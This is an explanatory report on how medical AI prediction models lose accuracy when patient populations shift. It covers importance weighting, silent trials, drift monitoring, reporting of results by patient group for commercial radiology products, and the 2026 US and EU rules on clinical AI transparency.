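Predictions tend to be worse when cohorts differ more. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* compared six surgical centres in the United States, Europe and Japan. The more two centres' patients and outcomes differed, the worse calibrated a model from one centre was at the other. The rank correlation between cohort difference and miscalibration was 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy.

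A simpler measure, the difference between two centres' average recurrence rates, did about as well or better, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.74. A hospital choosing among published models could therefore start with the one developed on patients whose recurrence rate was closest to its own. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the comparisons reuse the same six centres.

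### Importance weighting

Researchers can use importance weighting to estimate how a different mix of patients will change a model's accuracy. Suppose a model catches 90% of younger ill patients and 70% of older ones. At the hospital that tested it, 80% of the ill patients were younger, so its overall sensitivity was 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. At the new hospital, only 30% of the ill patients are younger. If the model does equally well there within each age group, its overall sensitivity will be 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 70% = 76%.

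The same answer comes from giving each ill patient in the test data a weight:

weight = share of such patients at the new hospital / share at the test hospital

Each younger patient gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each older one gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The weighted share of patients the model caught is again 76%.

Without outcomes, the new hospital has the ages of all its patients but doesn't know which of them are ill. That is enough if patients of the same age are equally likely to be ill in both hospitals. Weights based on all patients then differ from the ones above only by a constant factor, which cancels out in the average.

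With dozens of traits, few patients share exactly the same combination, so researchers can't directly count how common each combination is at each hospital. Instead, they calculate the weights from the classifier that tells the two groups apart. If they train it on equal numbers of patients from each hospital and it gives a patient an 80% chance of coming from the new one, such patients are 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as common there as at the other, so the patient's weight is 4.

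Weighting makes the estimate less certain, because a few patients count for a lot. A common formula for the number of equally weighted patients that would carry the same information is

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With 1,000 ill patients, 800 younger and 200 older, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²), or about 390. The margin of error around 76% grows from about 2.6 percentage points to 4.2. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had been older, each would have had a weight of 70, and the effective sample size would have been about 20.

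Developers can also use the weights while training a model, so that patients like those it will be used on count more. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) warns that this can be unstable in small samples. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025), which is about predicting students' results, tested weighting on simulated data. Weighting made predictions worse when the two populations were similar and better when they were very different.

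Using patients without recorded outcomes can also reduce the uncertainty. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) starts from the weighted estimate and adds guessed outcomes for every test patient and every patient at the new hospital. If the accuracy calculated from these guesses differs between the new hospital and the weighted test patients, the method moves the estimate by part of that difference.

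### When weighting fails

Weighting can't estimate accuracy for types of patients missing from the test data, because it only changes how much each tested patient counts. If the test hospital treated nobody over 90, the estimate applies only to the new hospital's patients aged 90 or under. Similarly, reweighting adult X-rays could not have shown how often the heart-size networks raised false alarms in infants.

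Weighting also fails under concept shift, when patients with the same recorded traits have different risks in the two places. This probably happened when Hossain and colleagues' model was moved from the survey to the hospital. In the survey, its AUROC was 0.847 for people under 45 and 0.829 for those aged 65 or over. Weighting by age would therefore have given an estimate of about 0.83 even if all the hospital's patients were 65 or over, but the actual AUROC there was 0.746.

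The two sources also defined the diseases differently. The survey relied on people's answers and standard measurements, and the hospital mainly on diagnosis codes. Weighting by more traits might have predicted more of the drop, but it could not have accounted for the different definitions.

### When only some patients have outcomes

Even the test hospital may lack outcomes for many of its patients, because a laboratory result exists only if a doctor ordered the test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, developed a method that allows for this and for a different mix of patients at the same time. It gives each tested patient two weights, which it multiplies:

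combined weight = (share at the new hospital / share at the test hospital) × (1 / chance of being tested)

If a certain kind of patient is twice as common at the new hospital as at the test hospital, and doctors at the test hospital order the test for one in four of these patients, each one tested counts 2 × 4 = 8 times in the accuracy estimate.

Weights this large make the estimate unstable, so the method adds a second model that predicts the first model's error for each kind of patient. The researchers average those predicted errors over the new hospital's patients and use the weights only to correct the second model's mistakes. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the weights and in the second model, so it is small if either is accurate.

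Ulichney and Coston tried the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive-care units. They picked a source hospital whose patients were close to the average and three others whose patients differed from it.

| Hospital | Patients | Number in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 208 (source) | About average in age and ethnicity | 1,301 |
| 443 | Younger, more African American | 1,829 |
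| 199 | Typical ages, more White | 2,120 |
| 283 | Older, more of "other" or unknown ethnicity | 1,049 |

In one experiment, researchers used real patients but simulated their outcomes, so they knew the model's true error at every hospital. They trained the model on 1,095 patients from hospital 208. They made older patients more likely to have the outcome, and recorded outcomes for about 30% of the source patients, including fewer and fewer older patients as the experiment went on.

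The combined method had the least bias at all three other hospitals. A method that allowed only for the mix of patients overestimated the error everywhere, and by more as the recording became more uneven. A method that allowed only for missing outcomes was about right at hospital 208 and biased elsewhere. The combined method's advantage was less clear in total error, which includes random variation as well as bias. One of the simpler methods did about as well as the combined method at hospital 443, and the other did about as well at hospital 199. The results for hospital 283 were too uncertain to rank the methods.

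The other experiment used real results from four tests, three for signs of heart or muscle damage and one for low blood oxygen. For BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, the combined method estimated a much larger error at hospitals 443 and 199 than the source hospital's own results suggested. The same was true of low blood oxygen at hospital 199. The estimates for the other two tests varied less between hospitals. Nobody can check these estimates, because the untested patients have no results.

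The method also assumes that the records contain everything that affects both who gets tested and who is ill. A doctor may order a test because a patient looks unwell, which the records don't show. When Ulichney and Coston simulated such a hidden factor, every method became more biased as the factor grew stronger. The same happened with a simulated concept shift.

### Scoring how familiar each patient is

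Azizmalayeri and colleagues looked at individual patients instead of whole hospitals. From a registry of 23,418 valve patients at 16 Dutch centres, they used the 10,693 patients at the five largest. They used data from four of these hospitals to build a model that predicts death within 30 days, then tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each hospital had been the test hospital once.

To measure how familiar a patient was, they used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress a record into a few numbers and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on records from the development hospitals rebuilds similar records well and unusual ones badly, so a larger rebuilding error means a less familiar patient. Unlike the classifier, the autoencoder needs only the development data for training. A developer could share it with other hospitals without sharing any patient's record.

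At four of the five hospitals, the model looked less accurate than in its internal test. To test whether it still worked on the kind of patient it was built for, the researchers weighted each hospital's patients to resemble the development cohort. This is the reverse of the weighting described above. The gap shrank or disappeared at three of the four hospitals, so the mix of patients explained most of it there.

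At Hospital 5, 2.7% of patients died, compared with 3.4% at the other hospitals. Weighting raised Hospital 5's rate only to 2.8%, which the researchers interpreted as a possible concept shift. But the difference amounts to about a dozen deaths, so it could also be due to chance.

At every hospital, the model did much worse on unfamiliar patients than on familiar ones. At Hospital 4, the error rose gradually with unfamiliarity, then jumped in the least familiar tenth of patients. The study measured error mainly by the Brier score, which is higher in groups where more people die, even if the predicted risks are accurate. Hospital 4 also had only about 78 deaths, so a tenth of its patients would include about eight on average. The AUROC also differed between familiar and unfamiliar patients, which makes it less likely that death rates explain the whole difference in error.

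### When to withhold a prediction

A hospital can use such a score to switch the model off for patients unlike those it was trained on, and leave the decision to the doctor. The hospital has to choose a cut-off, because there is no natural one. Azizmalayeri and colleagues set theirs so that 90% of the development patients would count as familiar.

With that cut-off, about one in ten patients should be unfamiliar at a hospital whose patients match the development cohort. If the share is small, as it was at Hospitals 2 and 3, the researchers consider it reasonable to use the model as it is and withhold its predictions for unfamiliar patients. At Hospitals 1, 4 and 5, a substantial share of patients were unfamiliar, so the researchers advise adapting the model before using it there.

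The model can be right about an unfamiliar patient, and a familiar patient can still be at unusual risk for reasons the records don't show. The score also does not detect concept shift. If predictions are withheld mostly from the oldest patients or from one ethnic group, those patients benefit less from the model than everyone else. A hospital should therefore count the withheld predictions by group, and should not judge the model only by its accuracy on the remaining patients.

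### Silent trials

The best check on any of these estimates is a silent trial. The hospital runs the model on its patients as they arrive, hides the predictions from the doctors, and later compares them with what happened. Because the doctors can't act on the predictions, the model can't harm patients or change the outcomes used to score it. Patel and colleagues recommended silent trials for sepsis alerts.

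*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model read ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicted which kidneys would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, but 0.50 on the 523 kidneys in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney.

The team first suspected the patients' age, which averaged 35 weeks, compared with 61 weeks in the original data. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs before the model read them, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

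A cohort table would have suggested that age was the problem here and missed the actual fault. Importance weighting would also have missed it, because it assumes that the model receives the same kind of input in both places. The original threshold also performed worse in the new hospital, where specificity was 32% even after the repair, compared with 69% in the original test.

After retraining on both sets of images, the model had an AUROC of 0.91 in another 711 kidneys. The team also checked its accuracy by sex, type of ultrasound machine and postal area, and sensitivity was above 90% in every group they could score. Sensitivity was 100% in girls, but only six of their kidneys needed surgery.

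A silent trial takes time for the same reason. Each group needs about 139 ill patients for a reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity, which means about 2,800 patients if 5% have the illness. The hospital can make a rough comparison with the weighted estimate sooner. If the trial gives a much lower figure, the hospital should look for a technical fault or a concept shift before blaming the mix of patients.

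Hospitals have little guidance on how to run silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 studies from 2015 to 2025, which varied widely in what they measured. Nearly all of them reported metrics such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the model's output against a diagnosis made on site. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the CANAIRI project is writing guidance and that the project's leader wants silent trials to become mandatory. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* suggests that silent trials should also cover calibration, accuracy by subgroup, missing data and how often the model is used on patients it wasn't built for.

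### Watching for later shifts

A hospital's patients keep changing after it adopts a model, and outcomes can take weeks or months to reach the records. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a way to notice changes without them. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a network that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. Their monitoring worked as follows:

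1. Collect the network's predictions for a reference group of earlier patients.
2. Collect its predictions for the patients of the last 14 days.
3. Run a statistical test of whether the two sets of predictions could have come from the same distribution, and raise an alarm if that is unlikely.
4. Move the 14-day window forward by a day and repeat.

Comparing predictions is simpler than comparing all 91 inputs, and it ignores changes that make no difference to the network.

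In separate comparisons of patient groups, the test detected shifts among patients under 65, with larger shifts in younger patients, and among patients from nursing homes. It found no shift between men and women. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, after which the AUROC for patients with lung disease fell by 0.12. It found no shift over the pandemic as a whole, but with the 14-day window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

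Subasri and colleagues also retrained the network whenever the alarm went off, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. They report that during the pandemic this raised the AUROC by 0.44 over an unchanged network. That figure is hard to accept at face value because it implies that the unchanged network's AUROC was 0.56 or lower.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. A daily test with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about four a year even if nothing had changed. Tests can also miss changes in small groups. If an ethnic group makes up 3% of patients, a large change within it barely moves the overall distribution, and a 14-day window may include too few of its members to test separately.

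This kind of monitoring can't detect every loss of accuracy. If a new treatment halved the death rate among patients whose records otherwise looked the same, the predictions would not change and the monitoring would raise no alarm, but the model would predict twice as many deaths as occurred. To detect this, the hospital has to keep collecting outcomes and comparing the model's predictions with them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review, found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire such models in practice.

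## What buyers of medical AI are told about patient groups

For most commercial medical AI products, nobody has published test results by patient group, so a hospital cannot reweight the results to match its own patients.

### Published tests of commercial products

In November 2024, Walston and colleagues searched for every peer-reviewed test of radiology AI on the market and found 545 studies of 252 products. They checked whether each study reported the number of patients in each group and whether it reported the product's accuracy for each group.

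| Trait | Studies with patient numbers by group | Studies with accuracy by group | Studies with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 62 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 67 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 9 | 8 |
| Any of these | 392 | 83 | 77 |

Sex was the best-reported trait, yet only 16% of the studies that counted men and women also gave results for each. Eight of the 545 studies gave both the number of patients in each racial or ethnic group and the results for each group. Twelve of the 45 studies that described their patients by race or ethnicity acknowledged that most belonged to a single group.

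The 77 studies with both kinds of information covered 52 of the 252 products, so a hospital considering any of the other 200 would have found no such study. More than half of the products, 135, had been the subject of only one study. The most studied was Lunit INSIGHT CXR, the chest X-ray software that researchers tested on Korean and German children, and 16 of its 34 studies gave results for at least one patient group. Results by group appeared in 30% of chest X-ray studies, 10% of CT studies and 8% of MRI studies.

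Walston and colleagues found no evidence that newer studies were more likely to report results by patient group. The odds of reporting rose by an estimated 3.9% a year, with a confidence interval from a 4.1% fall to a 12.7% rise. A 12.7% annual rise would more than triple the odds in ten years, so a real improvement is possible, but reporting remained rare. Manufacturer funding made no detectable difference either (odds ratio 1.01), though that estimate is also imprecise, with an interval from half the odds to almost double.

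The review covers only published work, and one researcher did the searching and selection. Manufacturers may have unpublished results by patient group, and regulators don't require them to publish the evidence they submit. Walston and colleagues point out that FDA authorisation, or the CE mark that a device needs for sale in the European Union, shows that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, but not that it is safe and unbiased in each patient group.

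### What regulators' documents contain

The FDA publishes a summary of each device it authorises, which buyers can read. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the summaries of 168 devices from 2024 and found that 73 (43.5%) gave the sex of the patients in the tests and 26 (15.5%) gave their race or ethnicity, in the categories White, Black, Asian and Other. Reporting on race seems to have improved. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites a study of 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, in which 3.6% of the summaries gave race or ethnicity and 0.9% gave any information on patients' social or economic position. Part of the difference may come from different counting methods.

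These figures show how often manufacturers described their test patients, but buyers also need to know how accurate a device is for each patient group. A manufacturer can state in its summary that 12% of the patients were Black without giving the device's sensitivity for them. The summary may also be out of date. Of the 168 devices, 28 came with a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make agreed updates without a new application, so a hospital may be using a later version than the one in the summary.

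Japanese buyers are told even less about patient groups. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the 20 approved products it examined came with accuracy figures by age, sex or ethnicity. Three had results by make of scanner. One program for lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on one company's machines and 69% on another's, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient.

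### AI against practitioners

A buyer also needs to know whether a product would do better than the hospital's own staff. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) collected studies of systems that regulators had approved or that hospitals were already using. It excluded 339 of the 510 studies found because the published information on patients or performance was incomplete. The remaining 171 covered 209,772 patients and compared AI with practitioners on the same cases. The table shows the average share of cases each got right.

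| Patients | AI | Practitioners | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.7% | 77.8% | <0.001 |
| Same country or city as the development cohort | 82.9% | 77.3% | <0.001 |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | 0.45 |
| China and the United States | 83.2% | 77.7% | <0.001 |
| Other countries | 79.5% | 77.6% | 0.23 |
| White and Asian | 82.0% | 78.1% | <0.001 |
| Black and multiracial | 79.7% | 79.2% | 0.93 |
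| High- and upper-middle-income countries | 81.6% | 77.5% | <0.001 |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | 0.48 |

The patients who clearly gained were those in China and the United States, White and Asian patients, and people in richer countries. Most of the evidence also comes from these groups. About 95% of the studies came from high- or upper-middle-income countries, and none came from a low-income country.

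The comparison by place is the most informative. The AI's accuracy was almost nine points lower on patients from another city or country than on patients from the place where it was developed, while the practitioners' accuracy was only one point lower. The two rows come from different studies, so the cases may also have differed in difficulty.

The other comparisons are weaker. The benefit was statistically significant for White and Asian patients but not for Black and multiracial patients. This doesn't prove that the benefit differed, because the second group was much smaller. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in the AI's own accuracy between the well-represented and under-represented groups. The racial categories are also rough. When a study didn't report race, the researchers inferred it from the country, so a Black patient in a British study could have counted as White.

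Chen and colleagues are fairly hopeful about the non-significant results. They argue that an AI that only matches a competent practitioner is still useful where specialists are scarce, and that hospitals should adapt such systems locally instead of waiting for one that works everywhere. This is reasonable, but the figures for lower-middle-income countries don't establish that the AI matches practitioners there, since they come from about eight studies and the AI scored 5.5 points lower. The researchers also warn that practitioners in poorer places may set a low standard because they are overworked or badly equipped, but in these few studies practitioners scored higher than in any other row of the table.

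The search ended in January 2024, so the results say little about systems based on large language models.

### What the law requires

Three sets of legal rules affect what developers and hospitals must do about patient groups, and all three changed or came under pressure in 2026.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the software that hospitals use for patients' records. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), since January 2025 any certified product that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give its users 31 facts about that tool. They include the population the tool is for, its training data, how its developer validated it and how well it performs. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes this as the first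 federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. In October 2026 ONC issued a rule that abolishes the requirement from 28 December.

The loss matters because the FDA's review of medical devices does not cover many tools built into electronic health records. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again at each update.

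The second American rule, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under one of its regulations, 45 CFR 92.210, hospitals, doctors and insurers must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools take race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. This duty falls on the users of a tool, not its developer. It covers only tools with such inputs, so a hospital could overlook a chest X-ray network that can recognise age or race from the image, although the general ban on discrimination still applies.

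In October 2026, ONC was still citing this anti-discrimination regulation as one reason for dropping its own requirement. But the regulation may have been weakened by a 2026 rule under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that the health department no longer uses disparate impact, a policy's unequal effect on different groups, to determine discrimination under Title VI. A model that is unintentionally less accurate for Black patients is a typical case of disparate impact. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change could make the regulation on decision tools harder to enforce against such a model, though how far the change reaches is unsettled.

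The European Union's AI Act goes furthest, but its main requirements for medical devices are not yet in force. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on, and to look for and correct biases. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups. Most of the studies in Walston and colleagues' review lack this information. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that a May 2026 political agreement confirmed that AI medical devices count as high-risk.

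These rules were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. An amendment, European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include systems that sort emergency patients by urgency.
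- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

The delay happened partly because member states had been slow to set up the authorities and procedures for checking compliance, and because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that developers would follow. By October 2026 those bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The rules could change again before 2028. The amendment lets the European Commission limit the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, and in December 2025 the Commission separately proposed simpler rules for medical devices.

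### What is only advice

The FDA decides which devices may go on sale, but its detailed expectations about patient groups are only recommendations. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, advises manufacturers to collect evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups. It includes an example of a model card, a short standard summary of what a model does and how its developer tested it. Every page of the draft is marked "Not for Implementation", and even the final version would not bind manufacturers. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, according to Chen's (2026) guide for manufacturers, *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, and an FDA agenda puts the final version on the agency's B-list, its lower-priority group.

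Researchers have written their own standards. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for articles about prediction models, calls for accuracy to be reported with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups, along with a description of anything done to make the model fair. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge whether a study's design is likely to have distorted its results and whether its patients resemble the readers' own. The STANDING Together recommendations, also from 2025, call for dataset publishers to document who is included and who is missing, and for dataset users to check how a model performs in different groups.

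Journals can make such checklists a condition of publication, but this doesn't affect manufacturers that publish nothing. Walston and colleagues ended their search only months after TRIPOD+AI appeared, so their results can't show whether it works. They recommend that studies also describe patient groups in a standard "facts label", like the one on food packaging.

### The case against stricter demands

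Critics of mandatory reporting point first to its cost. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts the official estimate of savings at $1.55 billion, but that figure is for ONC's whole package of deregulation, of which the 31 facts are one part. ONC argued that the burden discouraged investment and that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients. A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed the change. Some replied that the main readers were always the hospital staff who choose, buy and check software, not doctors at the bedside. Those staff need the information before a tool goes live. The California Attorney General (2026), writing to ONC about the proposal, compared the model card to a nutrition label.

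Cost is also a weak excuse for many of the gaps in the published research. Walston and colleagues' figures imply that 307 studies counted their men and women but did not report accuracy for each sex. The researchers already had the data, so they would have needed only a short extra analysis. New tests on more patients are more expensive. Walston and colleagues suggest that manufacturers, advocacy groups and shared testing laboratories could pay for them, and that journals should be more willing to publish tests of products already in use, which editors may not consider novel.

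Publishing results for small groups can mislead readers, who may mistake a very uncertain result for a real gap or for reassurance that there is none. But if each study publishes its patient numbers and results by group, other researchers can combine them, and a group that is too small in each study may be large enough in total. This works only for products with several studies. The review found ten studies of CAD4TB, which looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and six of them had enough ill patients of each sex on their own. It found only one study each for 135 other products.

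Privacy is a harder obstacle to reporting results by patient group. Patients may refuse to disclose their ethnicity, and results for a very small group could help someone identify the people in it. Walston and colleagues accept that demanding more data from patients is impractical. They propose that researchers label unknown values clearly and run a second test on a benchmark dataset in which patients' groups are known. A difference in accuracy between groups on that dataset would be a warning, but its size might differ among a hospital's own patients.

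European law has also changed to address this objection. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The 2026 amendment extends that permission to organisations that use such systems, which would include hospitals, and to other AI systems. The extension applies only in exceptional cases where the processing is strictly necessary.

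The remaining objection is that racial and ethnic categories are unclear. Hospitals often record race and ethnicity wrongly, countries define the groups differently, and a label such as "Asian" can hide opposite errors in the groups within it, as happened with the heart-risk equations. These are good reasons to explain how a study assigned patients to groups and to use narrower groups where there are enough patients. They don't explain the missing results for age and sex, which are much easier to record. Only 67 of the 545 studies reported accuracy by age, which had the largest accuracy gaps in most of the chest X-ray research.
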